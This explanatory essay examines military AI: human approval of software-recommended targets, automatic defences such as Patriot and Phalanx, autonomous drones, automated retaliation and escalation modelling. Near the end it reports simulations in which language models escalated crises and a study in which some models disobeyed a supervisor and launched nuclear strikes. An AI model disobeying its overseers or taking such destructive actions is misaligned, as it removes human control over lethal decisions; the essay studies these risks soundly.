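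An essay in War on the Rocks, a defence-policy outlet, is more pessimistic. It argues that Western militaries cannot keep their current model of human oversight at 1,000 strikes a day, which it calculates would leave about 86 seconds per decision. But 86 seconds is the average gap between strikes. It is the time available for each decision only if one person makes them all in turn, around the clock. Even a cell of 20 people, the number who used Maven in the Scarlet Dragon exercises, could spend about 14 minutes on each target if they did nothing else.

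For planned strikes, then, the amount of review depends largely on how many staff the attacker decides to assign to it. An attacker who chooses the date of the first strike can also do much of the review in the weeks before it. The calculation leaves out breaks, meetings and the difficulty of finding people who know the language and the area, so the real number of staff would be higher than 42, but a large military could probably still provide them.

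Extra reviewers help less when a target appears unexpectedly. If a launcher will move in five minutes, 42 people cannot complete a 30-minute review before it leaves, although several of them could check different parts of the file at once. The commander has to accept a weaker check or let the target go. The time pressure in these cases does not justify brief checks on a family home that will still be there tomorrow.

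Time alone doesn't prevent mistakes either. In August 2021, an American drone killed ten civilians in Kabul after analysts had followed a driver for about eight hours. They had interpreted what they saw on the assumption that he was planning an attack.

### What the approver sees

Defenders of the software can point to cases like Kabul as evidence that approval was an imperfect safeguard before AI arrived. They also argue that software lets people spend less time collecting information and more time thinking about it. Drinkall reports that Kathleen Hicks, then the deputy secretary of defense, said AI could speed up commanders' decisions and "improve the quality and accuracy of those decisions". If staff spent 97% of their time gathering data before Maven, as its founder said, automating that work could free much of their time for analysis.

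People under stress can also reject a machine's output when it is right. In 1988 the American cruiser USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655, killing all 290 people on board. Kahn and colleagues write that the ship's Aegis combat system correctly identified the aircraft as a civilian airliner and that the crew rejected the identification. The navy's inquiry supports a narrower version, in which Aegis recorded the aircraft climbing and sending a civilian transponder code, but members of the crew reported that it was descending and sending a military one. In either version, the crew would have done better to rely on the machine.

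This argument supports giving people accurate data more clearly than it supports giving them recommendations. Aegis had information about the aircraft's height that the crew could have read off a screen. When a program rates a man seven out of ten, the officer receives a conclusion and may have no way to see which facts it rests on. A blog post published by the ICRC, the Red Cross body that promotes the law of war, objects that people cannot properly understand how such systems reach their decisions.

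Critics also worry about options that never reach the approver. *When Algorithms Accelerate War, What Happens to Human Judgment?*, published by the Canadian think tank CIGI, argues that governments need to understand how AI shapes what commanders see as well as how quickly they act. War on the Rocks calls one version of this problem a "triage trap", in which the software's sorting determines which options a commander considers. A commander might carefully review five proposed targets and reject two without learning that the sixth option on the program's list was a less dangerous way to achieve the same aim.

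The same essay gives an example of what a narrow recommendation can miss. A senior enemy commander is in a compound in a crowded area, and the strike would be lawful. But the compound is near an important cultural site, and the commander is in touch with a faction that is secretly exploring a ceasefire. He is also about to leave for an unknown destination. In British practice, a legal adviser considers whether the force could lawfully strike, and a policy adviser considers whether it should. Software that confirms the commander's identity and estimates civilian deaths helps with the legal question, but an officer who approves the strike on that information alone has not considered whether the force should strike.

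Witnesses at a congressional hearing on 16 September 2026 also warned that human approval may not be enough to keep people in control of AI-enabled decisions, according to *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* (Oliverio, 2026). The Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission's hearing page, *Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain*, lists five witnesses, from Amnesty International USA, Human Rights Watch, the Carnegie Endowment, the Institute for Innovative Governance and the University of Massachusetts Boston. None of them represented the Pentagon or its suppliers, so the hearing could present the case against relying on approval but could not establish how American staff review targets.

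Kahn and colleagues point out that if standing procedures tell personnel to trust an algorithm more than its accuracy warrants, the resulting errors come from the organisation rather than from individual bias. Neither better data nor better-trained approvers would fix this problem. The Israeli officers described something close to such a procedure when they said they were to treat Lavender's listing of a junior militant much like an order. Even an officer with no automation bias would have approved the same names if he followed that instruction.

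### Which remedies have evidence behind them

The best-supported remedy is to have approvers check the software's output against independent evidence. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2025 review by Romeo and Conti, which found that the most effective designs get people to question an algorithm's output and verify it themselves. Explanations that are too simple or hard to follow can make misplaced trust more likely. This evidence must come mostly from civilian work, because Kahn and colleagues describe their own study as the first direct experimental evidence on automation bias in a military population.

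An invented example shows why reviewers need independent evidence. Suppose that 100 of 1,000 proposed targets are wrong, and that a reviewer catches half of the wrong ones but also refuses 5% of the sound ones. The approved list then has 855 sound targets and 50 wrong ones. If a second reviewer with the same error rates works from separate evidence, and the two make their mistakes independently, 812 sound targets and 25 wrong ones remain. If the second reviewer reads the same file and makes the same mistakes, the list still has 50 wrong targets. At Minab, one recent satellite image would have been more useful than a dozen reviewers reading the database entry and agreeing that the site was a military facility.

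The most ambitious proposal in the War on the Rocks essay is to use AI as a "live red team" that continuously challenges targeting recommendations on legal, ethical and strategic grounds. For every target, it could look for recent images, earlier mistakes of the same kind or objections from allies. But it would share the errors of the program that recommends targets if it used the same data, and the essay acknowledges that questioning a machine's reasoning can use up the time the machine saved. The essay reports no trial of the proposal.

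A military force can measure directly whether approval works by seeding errors. It mixes target files it knows to be wrong into the normal flow and counts how many the reviewers reject. Airport security does something similar by inserting fake images of weapons into X-rays of real luggage. No published trial has applied this method to military targeting.

Such a trial would take fairly little extra work. Adding 100 false files to 1,000 real ones would add 50 person-hours of review, at half an hour per file. If the reviewers refused 50 of the 100, the 95% confidence interval for their true detection rate would run from about 40% to 60%. With only 20 false files and ten refusals, it would run from about 27% to 73%, which is too wide to be much use. The false files would have to resemble real mistakes, such as a phone that has changed hands, or the reviewers would learn to spot them. The force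 would also need a reliable way to prevent an attack on any planted target that a reviewer approved. As in a test of the software itself, the trial would have to include some files known to be sound.

Audits take longer, but they use real decisions. Investigators re-examine a random sample of approved targets with evidence the approver didn't have. The officers' account of Lavender describes something similar, a check of several hundred names that produced the 90% figure. The army reportedly responded by dropping most of the individual checks, and another force might also use an audit's result to justify less review. An audit's result applies to the list at one threshold and one moment, so a force that lowers the threshold needs another audit.

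Audits and inquiries can do little without records. A War on the Rocks essay notes that the review of the Kabul strike could reconstruct what the analysts saw and assumed, and argues that AI systems must allow the same. Tech Policy Press' *AI Warfare Is Outpacing Our Ability to Control It* points out, citing Iraq in 2024, that a force may not even know whether it used AI in a strike.

Requiring approvers to write down their reasons would help fill this gap, though people in a hurry tend to paste the same sentence each time. It would be worse if the software wrote the reasons, as Maven reportedly does when it drafts legal justifications for strikes. An automatic log of which images the approver opened, and for how long, would be harder to fake. No one has published a test of whether either kind of record leads approvers to catch more wrong targets.

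Limits on the pace of review are also untested. A force could, for example, set a minimum review time for planned strikes on homes or cap the number of files that one person approves in a shift. The usual objection is that an enemy without such limits would gain an advantage. This is a strong objection when the target is a missile launcher about to fire, but much weaker when it is a junior militant asleep at home. A minimum time guarantees only that the file stays open, so the force would also need to measure the errors reviewers catch.

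Human Rights Watch's *Addressing Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026) goes further than these proposals by calling for a moratorium on AI as the basis for targeting decisions. A moratorium would prevent approvers from deferring to the software's choice of target, but it would also give up the chance for software to catch errors like the one at Minab.

The power to refuse may be the hardest remedy to put into practice, because almost every military already grants it formally. War on the Rocks argues that commanders have every incentive to want good safeguards, since a mistake could end their career or put them in prison. But some of the Israeli officers described pressure to keep the number of targets up. Under that pressure, an officer may approve a doubtful file even if he has half an hour to review it and a recent image. A force could test whether its officers feel free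 to refuse by comparing how many deliberately planted errors they reject in a training exercise with how many they reject during a campaign, when their commander is waiting for more targets.

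## Which weapons already fire without waiting for a person, and within what limits?

Even a quick review takes a person several seconds, and some attacks leave less time. An anti-tank missile flying at 250 metres a second reaches a tank 100 metres away in 0.4 seconds. Armed forces have therefore let some defensive weapons fire by themselves for decades. SIPRI's *Mapping the development of autonomy in weapon systems* (2017) found automatic air defences in at least 89 countries and traced the first to the Second World War.

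### How an automatic defence gets from detection to fire

The Phalanx, a rapid-firing gun that protects a ship against missiles, is one of the simplest weapons that can fire without waiting for a person. Its radar detects nearby objects. According to SIPRI, its computer checks whether an object is approaching, whether it is on course to hit the ship, and whether its speed is within a set range. If the object meets all three conditions, the gun can fire.

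The computer judges the object by its movement alone, without identifying it. This is usually enough, because hardly anything except a weapon flies straight at a warship at high speed. But a friendly aircraft flying that way could pass the same tests, and guns of this kind seldom have equipment for recognising one.

People make most of the decisions beforehand. They choose where to put the gun, adjust the range of speeds and decide when to switch it on. An operator then watches and can stop it. The ship's gun can also shoot at fast attack boats, but the land version, Centurion, engages only incoming projectiles, apparently because a mistake on land is more likely to hurt somebody.

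Missile batteries such as Patriot and Israel's Iron Dome defend larger areas and have more objects to tell apart. Crews load the flight paths of civilian and friendly aircraft to create zones in which it is safe to fire. A friend-or-foe system also sends coded radio queries, and an aircraft that replies correctly is friendly. One that doesn't reply may be an enemy or a friend with a broken transponder. When several missiles arrive together, the software selects which to engage first. Iron Dome also predicts where a rocket will land, which determines whether it is worth intercepting.

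According to *Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017), the Patriot missile system needs an operator's approval to fire in semi-automatic mode, but in automatic mode it fires unless an operator stops it. An operator can also abort the interceptor in flight. Aegis, the combat system that links an American warship's radars to its missiles, also has a fully automatic mode, which crews use only for self-defence against anti-ship cruise missiles.

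Vehicle protection systems give people the least opportunity to intervene. They detect an incoming rocket and fire a small charge or projectile at it. SIPRI identified 17 models, all designed to do this without human input. It cites a report estimating that a system with a reaction time of 300 milliseconds could stop a typical anti-tank missile only if the enemy launched it from at least 400 metres away, while a system that reacts in half a millisecond could stop one launched from within 10 metres. The crew can switch the system off, but nobody could approve each shot in time. The explosive charge can injure people standing near the vehicle, although Israel's Trophy system reportedly caused no civilian casualties in the 2014 Gaza war.

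### Why many critics accept these weapons

PAX, a Dutch peace organisation that campaigns against autonomous weapons, acknowledges in *Increasing Complexity* (2023) that guns like the Phalanx have raised far fewer legal and ethical concerns. Stop Killer Robots' *Increasing autonomy in weapons systems* (2022) notes that militaries first used autonomous targeting mainly at sea and in the air, which are generally less complex environments than land.

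Landmines are the exception because they operate without such limits. ICRC's *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026) classes them as unsophisticated autonomous weapons, because a sensor sets them off and no person chooses the victim. A mine can stay active for years, unwatched, where civilians walk. The humanitarian consequences led many states to ban anti-personnel mines.

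The ICRC explains the difference by how much a commander can foresee. Someone who switches on an autonomous weapon doesn't know exactly what it will hit or when, so to comply with the law they have to judge in advance every strike it might make, across the whole area and for as long as it stays active. This is manageable for a gun that shoots at missiles over open water for ten minutes, but close to impossible for a weapon that searches a town for a week, because a house that fighters are using today may be a family's home tomorrow.

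The ICRC therefore wants a treaty that bans two kinds of autonomous weapon: those whose effects users cannot sufficiently understand, predict and explain, and those that target people. For the rest, ICRC recommendations set out four kinds of limit:

- **Targets:** for example, only objects that are military by nature, such as missiles, radars and warships.
- **Duration, area and scale:** tight enough for a person to exercise judgement over a specific attack.
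- **Situation:** for example, only places where no civilians or civilian objects are present.
- **Supervision:** a person who can intervene in time and switch the weapon off.

The 2026 paper adds that some weapons should destroy or disable themselves where necessary. The list is a proposal for new rules, although the ICRC believes existing law already imposes strict constraints. Some current defences would not easily meet the proposed rules. For example, a Centurion gun protecting a base in a city shoots only at objects, but it fires over areas where people live.

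Governments can also use the history of these weapons to argue against new rules. Watts's *Written Evidence (AIW0014)* to the British Parliament quotes the American delegation to UN talks as saying that states have used autonomous functions in weapons "for decades". They have, but mostly in weapons with narrow tasks, so this experience provides little support for using autonomous weapons in towns or against people.

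Buyers have sometimes insisted on tighter limits. The South Korean company DODAAM designed its Super aEgis II sentry gun to detect people by heat and movement and fire on them by itself. According to SIPRI, prospective users worried about mistakes and asked for safeguards. DODAAM added a mode in which an operator must enter a password and give the command to fire, and said that all its customers had chosen it.

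### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, Patriot batteries engaged all nine ballistic missiles that threatened the areas they defended, and none caused damage. The batteries also shot down two allied aircraft, killing three airmen. The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the Pentagon, called the missile defence a substantial success overall but found serious faults in how the batteries operated.

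The first aircraft was a British Tornado returning to its base in Kuwait in the early hours of 23 March. As it began to descend, a Patriot computer classified it as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars. The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004) summarises the British inquiry, which found the classification rules much too broad because they covered such missiles worldwide, not just the threat from Iraq. The Tornado didn't answer the friend-or-foe query, most likely because its transponder had lost power without alerting the crew.

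The battery lacked the codes for a second type of query, and its communications equipment was still on the way from the United States, so the crew had a poor picture of the surrounding airspace. They had about a minute to decide. The army had trained them to react quickly and trust the system, and they fired. If they had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the aircraft as its path changed.

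The American account, *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004), traces the misidentification to the failed transponder and says the crew followed their rules. The British inquiry listed eight contributory factors, including those rules. The British list is more useful for preventing another shootdown, because some transponders will fail in a war with tens of thousands of flights.

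After losing the Tornado, commanders left the batteries in automatic mode but put the launchers on standby, so that someone could check the target before a missile was fired. Hawley, an army psychologist who worked on Patriot for more than 35 years, describes how this precaution failed. Radar interference created a false ballistic missile track. An officer at battalion level ordered the launchers to "ready", intending only to prepare, but the batteries were still in automatic mode, so the first available launcher fired. The interceptor's seeker found an American F-18 instead of a missile, and the interceptor destroyed the aircraft.

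In both cases the computer made the first mistake. The crew in the Tornado case then had a brief but real chance to reject its classification. In the second case, the officer gave an order without realising that it would lead to the launch. An army inquiry recommended reprimanding him for not aborting the interceptor in flight. Hawley thought that unfair, because the crews had done what the army had trained them to do.

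The U.S. Army Research Laboratory put friendly fire at 18% of Patriot engagements in the war, or two of 11. Coalition aircraft flew 41,000 sorties in the same period, so the two mistaken shootdowns amount to an error rate of about 0.005%. Friendly fire still made up a large share of engagements because enemy missiles were so rare. The NSA's search for couriers had the same base-rate problem.

The Defense Science Board recommended giving operators more control. Hawley was less hopeful about this remedy because, he argues, people are very bad at watching a machine for hours and then stepping in at the right moment. An American general described the job to Hawley's laboratory as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". Hawley wanted longer training with difficult cases, so that crews would learn when to distrust the system. By 2017, the army had added some cases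 like those from Iraq to its training, but similar mistakes still occurred in tests when events did not follow the script.

He still thinks automatic fire is necessary against a large salvo of ballistic missiles, which could overwhelm human operators. The best setting therefore depends on how many enemy missiles and friendly aircraft are in the air. Some delay to check a target makes sense when there are nine enemy missiles among 41,000 friendly flights, but the same delay could lead to many more deaths than it prevents when 50 missiles arrive at once and no friendly aircraft are nearby.

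### What went wrong on the Vincennes

People made both the mistake and the decision to fire when the USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655 in 1988. The ship was fighting Iranian gunboats at the time, and the airliner had just taken off from an airfield that Iran's military also used. The captain made his decision about three minutes and 40 seconds after learning of a possible threat, according to the inquiry report quoted in the Los Angeles Times' *Iran Airbus Crash Tied to U.S. Errors*.

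The US Department of Defense's *Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight 655* (1988) includes a review by the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff that explains two of the errors. An operator had pointed the friend-or-foe query at the airfield, and the query area did not follow the aircraft unless somebody moved it by hand, so the query may have picked up a military code from another plane. The false reports that the aircraft was descending began less than half a minute before the decision to fire.

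The chairman suggested that Aegis should display directly whether an aircraft was rising or falling. But he doubted that the altitude error had decided the outcome, because the crew had already labelled the aircraft "unidentified assumed hostile", and it was approaching and had not answered repeated warnings. He concluded that the captain had acted reasonably and that Iran bore most of the responsibility. He was a senior American officer judging other American officers, so his verdict on blame deserves some caution. His point about the label still matters, because if a crew must treat an unidentified aircraft as hostile, a clearer altitude display may not stop them from shooting it down.

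The Phalanx's narrow automatic tests might have done better here, because an airliner climbing past 13,000 feet is not on a path to hit a ship and they would probably have excluded it. But the captain feared that the aircraft would launch a missile, and those tests wouldn't detect that danger until the missile was in the air. He had to judge what the pilot intended, and Aegis could not do that and was not built to identify even the type of aircraft.

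### Weapons that search for a target

Radar-hunting munitions such as Israel's Harpy stay within the first of the ICRC's limits, because a military radar is plainly a military object, but they loosen the others. Harpy can search a large area for hours, and the radar it finds may stand beside a hospital or belong to friendly forces. In 2003, according to the Defense Science Board, the crew of an American aircraft mistook a friendly Patriot battery for an enemy missile site and attacked it.

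Britain's Dual-Mode Brimstone missile can also search for targets. According to SIPRI, an operator gives it an area and a type of target, in this case armoured vehicles, and it rejects anything that doesn't match. Before launch, the operator has to judge whether there are friendly forces or civilians in the area. That judgement becomes less reliable as more time passes between the last look at the area and the strike.

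### Following a target and choosing one

Ukrainian drones that finish an attack after jamming cuts the pilot's link have spread quickly. Trench Art, a journalist's newsletter, dates the large-scale use of AI guidance to 2025 on short-range drones and 2026 on medium-range ones.

In the basic version, the pilot selects a vehicle on the screen. The software stores an image of the vehicle, looks for the best match in each new frame of video and steers the drone towards it. The ICRC doesn't class a drone that only locks on to a predefined target as an autonomous weapon.

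A drone can still hit something other than the target its pilot chose. The Institute for the Study of War's *The Battlefield AI Revolution Is Not Here Yet* describes footage from January 2024 in which a Russian Lancet drone locked on to an armoured vehicle, then swerved at the last moment and struck a pile of debris. A tracking failure like this could harm civilians even when the pilot has chosen the target correctly.

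A drone needs an object detector to choose a target, and it may then attack something that the pilot has never seen. CSIS's *Ukraine’s Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare* describes Ukrainian software that can both recognise targets and guide a drone through the last stretch of its flight. The software's settings determine which of these it does. For example, if the link has failed and the tank that the pilot chose disappears behind trees, a drone that looks for another tank is starting to choose its own target, while one that abandons the attack is not.

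Euromaidan Press' *How Ukraine is integrating AI into its long-range drone strike system* (2026) reports the Ukrainian defence ministry's account of long-range drones that navigate by comparing the ground with stored satellite pictures. Near the end of the flight, they switch to autonomous control and identify military equipment in live video. A person may have chosen the airfield and left the software to choose among the aircraft parked there. This delegates much less to the software than letting it choose among vehicles on a public road.

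It is unclear how often Ukrainian drones choose their own targets. Semafor's *Militaries mull the use of AI in war* (2026) says they are increasingly able to do so when jamming prevents direct control. A programmer with Ukraine's National Guard told Euromaidan Press' *Killer robots don’t exist yet but Ukraine and Russia are getting closer* that existing systems had only "task-level autonomy", such as tracking, navigation and locking on. Ukraine's official position, according to *Ukrainian Drones Use AI to Hit Targets Despite Jamming*, is that a human must make any decision to strike. These accounts could all be true if the drones have the ability but units seldom use it. A recording of the image the pilot selected and the drone's final frames could help show which of them chose the target, if it survived the explosion or reached the operator beforehand.

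Like the Phalanx, weapons that shoot down drones fire at uncrewed objects in the air, but a small drone may belong to a photographer, a farmer or the police, whereas an incoming missile is always military. A drone's speed and direction don't show whether it is military. The pilot of Ukraine's LITAVR interceptor confirms the target by eye and presses a button, and the interceptor then flies to it by itself, according to *LITAVR drone interceptors get terminal guidance system*. The pilot can still control its thrust and detonate it.

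Military leaders want to act faster against drones. Vincent (2026), in *Hegseth issues ‘corrected copy’ of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance*, reports that the American defence secretary told officials in November to record any delay or refusal of a request to use counter-drone weapons as a "risk of inaction". The order concerns approvals and does not call for automatic fire. But if officials had to record the risk of waiting and not the risk of shooting down the wrong aircraft, they would tend to favour weapons that need fewer checks.

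### Firing back at the source

Some defences already calculate where an attack came from. SIPRI reports that Trophy can locate the shooter, but does not report that it fires back. Automatic counter-fire would also shoot back at that location, and a cyber version would disable the computer from which an attack seemed to come. Neither meets the conditions that make the Phalanx acceptable.

| | Phalanx at sea | Automatic fire at a launcher | Automatic cyber counterattack |
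|---|---|---|---|
| Target | An object in flight | A calculated position, often with people at it | A computer that may belong to a bystander |
| Area | Close to the ship | Up to many kilometres away | No fixed boundary |
| Duration | Seconds | The position is soon out of date | Effects may outlast the attack |
| Civilians | Usually few | Unknown unless somebody looks | Often share the network |
| Supervision | An operator can stop the gun | A shell cannot be recalled | Too fast for a person to check the source |

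A launcher that drives away at 36 kilometres an hour is 600 metres from its firing point after one minute, so a shell aimed at that point would miss it and hit whoever was still there. Even a correct location does not show who is nearby. A crew that fires a rocket from the courtyard of an apartment block may have broken the law by using the residents as cover, but the residents remain civilians. Somebody still has to weigh the expected harm to them against the value of destroying the launcher.

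Interception also weakens the case for striking back immediately. Once the Phalanx has destroyed a missile, the crew has at least some time to examine the launch site. That time may be short, because the launcher could fire again within a minute and the next missile might get through. This is a good reason to prepare the counter-strike automatically, so that the position, recent images and a suitable weapon are ready when an officer decides whether to approve it. Fully automatic fire would be easier to justify if the target were a warship on the open sea, or in a small area that observers had just confirmed was empty of civilians.

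Mistaken attribution is harder to fix. The false missile track that led to the loss of the F-18 could also have produced a false launch point. If a battery had fired at that point automatically, it would have attacked a place from which nobody had launched anything. Real attacks can mislead as well. An armed group might fire from a neighbouring country's territory in the hope that the reply would draw that country into the war. Even a perfect radar track shows only where the missile came from, not who ordered the launch. (Two automated systems could also keep answering each other, a danger that the next section takes up.)

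Attackers are harder to identify in cyberspace because they commonly work through other people's computers. In 2014 Edward Snowden, the former contractor who leaked NSA documents, told WIRED that the agency was developing a program called MonsterMind. He said it would automatically detect and block foreign cyberattacks, and could strike back without a person involved. The claim rests on his word, and the NSA has not confirmed it. Snowden warned that an attacker in one country could make an attack seem to come from another, so the automatic reply might hit a hospital there.

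A high success rate in tests would not remove this danger. A program that identified the right source in 95% of past attacks would hit about ten wrong computers if it retaliated against 200 similar attacks. An enemy who knew how the program worked could do far more damage by producing the kind of attack it gets wrong, and could even choose the victim.

MonsterMind, as Snowden described it, both blocked hostile traffic and struck back. Blocking is the cyber equivalent of interception. It happens mainly on the defender's own network, and the defender can undo it if the traffic turns out to be harmless. Striking back means entering or disabling somebody else's machine. That could be worth the risk if the machine were directing an attack on hospitals and nothing else would stop it. In most cases, though, defenders can block the traffic or disconnect the affected systems at once, then take hours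 or days to find out who was responsible.

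## Could automated retaliation escalate a conflict that neither side wanted?

Two automated systems could in principle keep returning each other's fire until a mistake became a battle. Some analysts call this a "flash war", and CSIS's *Algorithmic Stability* lists it among the risks they expect from military AI. CNAS (2021), a Washington think tank, reports that Chinese scholars use the term battlefield "singularity", and some Americans "hyperwar", for combat too fast for people to follow. It warns that people might then lose control over escalation and find it harder to end the war. No known war has started this way, so the evidence consists of reasoning, arithmetic and wargames.

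### From a false alarm to an exchange of fire

Suppose two states, A and B, have set batteries along their border to fire automatically at the source of any attack. Radar interference gives one of A's batteries a false missile track, as happened with the Patriots in 2003. The battery calculates where the missile would have come from, fires at that spot and kills several of B's soldiers. One of B's batteries detects this real attack, which nobody in B provoked, and fires back. Its shells land in A and make the false alarm look correct.

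From then on, each system is responding to a real attack, so neither is making a mistake, and officers on both sides have good evidence that the other side is shooting at them. Several more exchanges of fire could follow before either government works out what happened and contacts the other.

For such an escalation to happen, one side's software must be allowed to fire at launchers as well as incoming weapons. The other side must respond automatically, or at least very quickly, and both need enough ammunition and working launchers to continue. Cyber and electronic warfare may come closest to meeting these conditions. According to an article from the Sasakawa Peace Foundation in Japan, attacks in these areas happen at machine speed, so defenders will have to let machines react without human involvement.

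For an automated exchange of fire to become a war, leaders would also have to keep fighting after they learned of it. This is the weakest step in the argument for accidental escalation, because governments can choose not to retaliate for a loss. Iran and the United States did not go to full-scale war after the USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner. But a government would find it harder to accept that an attack was a mistake after ten rounds of fire than after one.

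### How far the stock-market comparison goes

The term "flash war" recalls the "flash crash" of 6 May 2010. That afternoon, an automated program sold a large quantity of American stock-index futures, contracts tied to the future level of share prices. Other programs bought the contracts and rapidly resold them to one another as prices fell. Many traders withdrew, and share prices plunged within minutes before recovering most of the loss.

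The crash is good evidence that programs can together produce a result that none of their owners intended. However, the futures exchange had an automatic brake that stopped trading in the contracts for five seconds, and their price began to recover when trading resumed. Exchanges later cancelled many of the trades made at the most extreme prices, and regulators introduced trading halts for individual shares.

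Two hostile armies have no common authority that can stop them both at once, as a stock exchange can stop traders, and nobody can cancel a strike afterwards. A trader loses little when trading halts because everyone else has to stop too, whereas an army that holds its fire alone may be hit again. In a market crash, low prices also attract buyers, who slow the fall. Some things slow a war too, such as launchers running empty, but they may take effect only after many people have died.

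Armies have one advantage over financial markets in stopping automated escalation. If each side attacks only in reply to the other, either can end the fighting by not replying, without needing an exchange or a regulator to intervene.

### A toy model

A simple model shows when replies grow and what might stop them. Let the first blow have a size of 1, and let each reply be k times the blow received. After n replies, the size of the latest blow is

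kⁿ

The value of k, the size of each reply relative to the blow it answers, depends on both what a side intends and what it perceives. If both sides mean to match each blow but overestimate the damage they suffer by 20%, k is 1.2. The tenth reply is then about 6.2 times as large as the first blow, although neither side decided to escalate. If k is 0.8, the tenth reply is about a tenth of the first blow.

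Even an exchange that is dying down can do several times the damage of the first blow. If each reply does 0.8 times the damage of the strike before it (k = 0.8), the first blow and ten replies together do about 4.6 times the damage of the first blow alone. At k = 1.2, they do about 32 times as much.

Speed determines how many replies take place before anyone can intervene. The table assumes that leaders need an hour to stop the exchange.

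| Time between replies | Replies in an hour | Latest blow, k = 1.2 | Latest blow, k = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 minutes | 2 | 1.4 | 0.64 |
| 6 minutes | 10 | 6.2 | 0.11 |
| 2 minutes | 30 | 237 | 0.001 |

No army could escalate its fire to 237 times the first blow, so that figure is not a forecast. But the table does show that faster replies are dangerous only when k is above 1, and that they end the exchange sooner when k is below 1.

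A cap on the size of replies stops them from growing but doesn't end the exchange. If both sides limit themselves to twice the first blow, they reach the limit at the fourth reply and can keep firing at that level until they run out of ammunition. A cap on the number of replies can end the automatic exchange. If A's battery may fire back once and must then wait for an officer, the exchange ends with B's first reply, even if B has no cap.

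A forced delay also works when only one side adopts it, because B has nothing to answer while A waits. If A holds each reply for 30 minutes and B answers after six, the two sides exchange only two replies in the first hour, instead of the ten they would exchange if both answered after six minutes. A might also discover during the first half-hour that the missile never existed, in which case it would have no reason to reply and the exchange would not begin.

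The delay is riskier if the attack was real, because B might keep firing and destroy A's launchers. Waiting is therefore much safer for A if it has good interceptors and launchers that can survive an attack.

One side's restraint can offset some overreaction by the other. If side A answers each attack with 0.8 times the damage it suffered and side B with 1.2 times, each pair of replies multiplies the violence by 0.96, so the exchange slowly shrinks. But this requires A to estimate the damage correctly. If A aims for 0.8 and overestimates the damage by 30%, it actually inflicts 1.04 times what it suffered.

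The model's main weakness is that it treats violence as a continuous quantity, whereas states often react to thresholds, such as the first death or the first strike on their territory. In a simulated amphibious war described in a document released by the U.S. Department of Defense (2014), China avoided striking American forces but did not realise that another of its attacks was already enough to bring the United States in. The United States then struck the Chinese mainland, which crossed China's red line. Each side had misjudged how the other would respond, and a cap on the size of replies would not have corrected that.

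### RAND's wargame with automated forces

RAND, an American research institute, tested some of these ideas in a wargame for *Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* (2020). Participants played out a future conflict in East Asia in which China, the United States and American allies had many autonomous systems. The Sasakawa article describes the moves.

The United States began with a cyberattack that cut a Chinese aircraft carrier off from China's central AI decision-support system. The attack had little effect because the carrier was not very modern. Japan and the United States then held exercises near the disputed Senkaku Islands with their ships' missile defences set to fully autonomous, while China only watched.

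China's AI next directed a single destroyer to blockade one Japanese port. The American players could not see the point of this, and the blockade failed. China then began unrestricted submarine warfare and sank an uncrewed Japanese cargo ship. When Japan and the United States sent forces to hunt the submarines, China shot down their uncrewed aircraft. Japan and the United States responded by sinking a crewed Chinese submarine, which caused the first deaths of the game. China retaliated with a full-scale missile attack on their fleets. The fleets took casualties and withdrew. The American players said that if the game had continued, they would have considered attacking China's carriers.

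RAND concluded that the speed of autonomous systems had led to inadvertent escalation in the wargame. In the Sasakawa account, misunderstanding seems at least as important as speed. China's players may have considered attacks on uncrewed ships and aircraft low-risk because nobody died, but those attacks provoked a response that killed people. The game therefore tested escalation between partly automated forces, but it did not isolate a loop in which two machines react to each other.

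RAND considered escalation less likely when people make most of the decisions and machines make up most of the force, because people can intervene and losing a machine creates less pressure to retaliate. It considered machine decisions combined with crewed ships the most dangerous arrangement. In the game, Japan and the United States were closer to the safer arrangement and China to the more dangerous one. But the safer approach also let China decide when to escalate, which gives commanders a reason to automate even if they accept that automation raises the risk of escalation.

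This was a single game, so other players might have reached a different result. The players also had to imagine how future machines would behave.

### What language models do in simulated crises

Researchers have since replaced the players with language models. No armed force has said that it lets a language model fire back by itself, so the experiments are more relevant to cases where software recommends retaliation and people have little time to reject it.

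Rivera and colleagues ran an influential early experiment in 2024. Elbaum and Panter (2025) adapted it in *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* to test whether simple instructions could reduce escalation. In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had models lead rival nuclear powers through longer crises. Two other studies looked at single decisions. In *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026) varied the country and the wording, and in *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?*, Touchent (2026) varied the language.

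| Experiment | Models | Runs | Options | What it measures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rivera and colleagues | Five, including GPT-4 and Claude 2.0 | 10 per simulation | 27 actions | Escalation over 14 days |
| Elbaum and Panter | Mistral-7B | 10 per treatment | 27 actions | Escalation over 14 days |
| Payne | GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4, Gemini 3 Flash | 21 games, 329 turns | 30 actions | Escalation, and reactions to nuclear moves |
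| Jensen and colleagues | Eight | 5 per prompt | 5 in a crisis | Nuclear threats or use, without separating first use from retaliation |
| Touchent | Nine | 30 per condition | 11 levels of pressure | First use against an opponent that cannot retaliate |

In the experiment by Rivera and colleagues, one model played all eight countries in each simulation, which began with a neutral situation, an invasion or a cyberattack. All five models escalated at first, sometimes suddenly, and none de-escalated over the whole simulation. GPT-4-Base, the only model without further training based on human ratings of its answers, escalated the most. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026) reports that peaceful actions were still more common than escalatory ones. It also describes a 2025 study by Xu and colleagues in which some of 12 newer models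 disobeyed a supervisor's orders and launched nuclear strikes.

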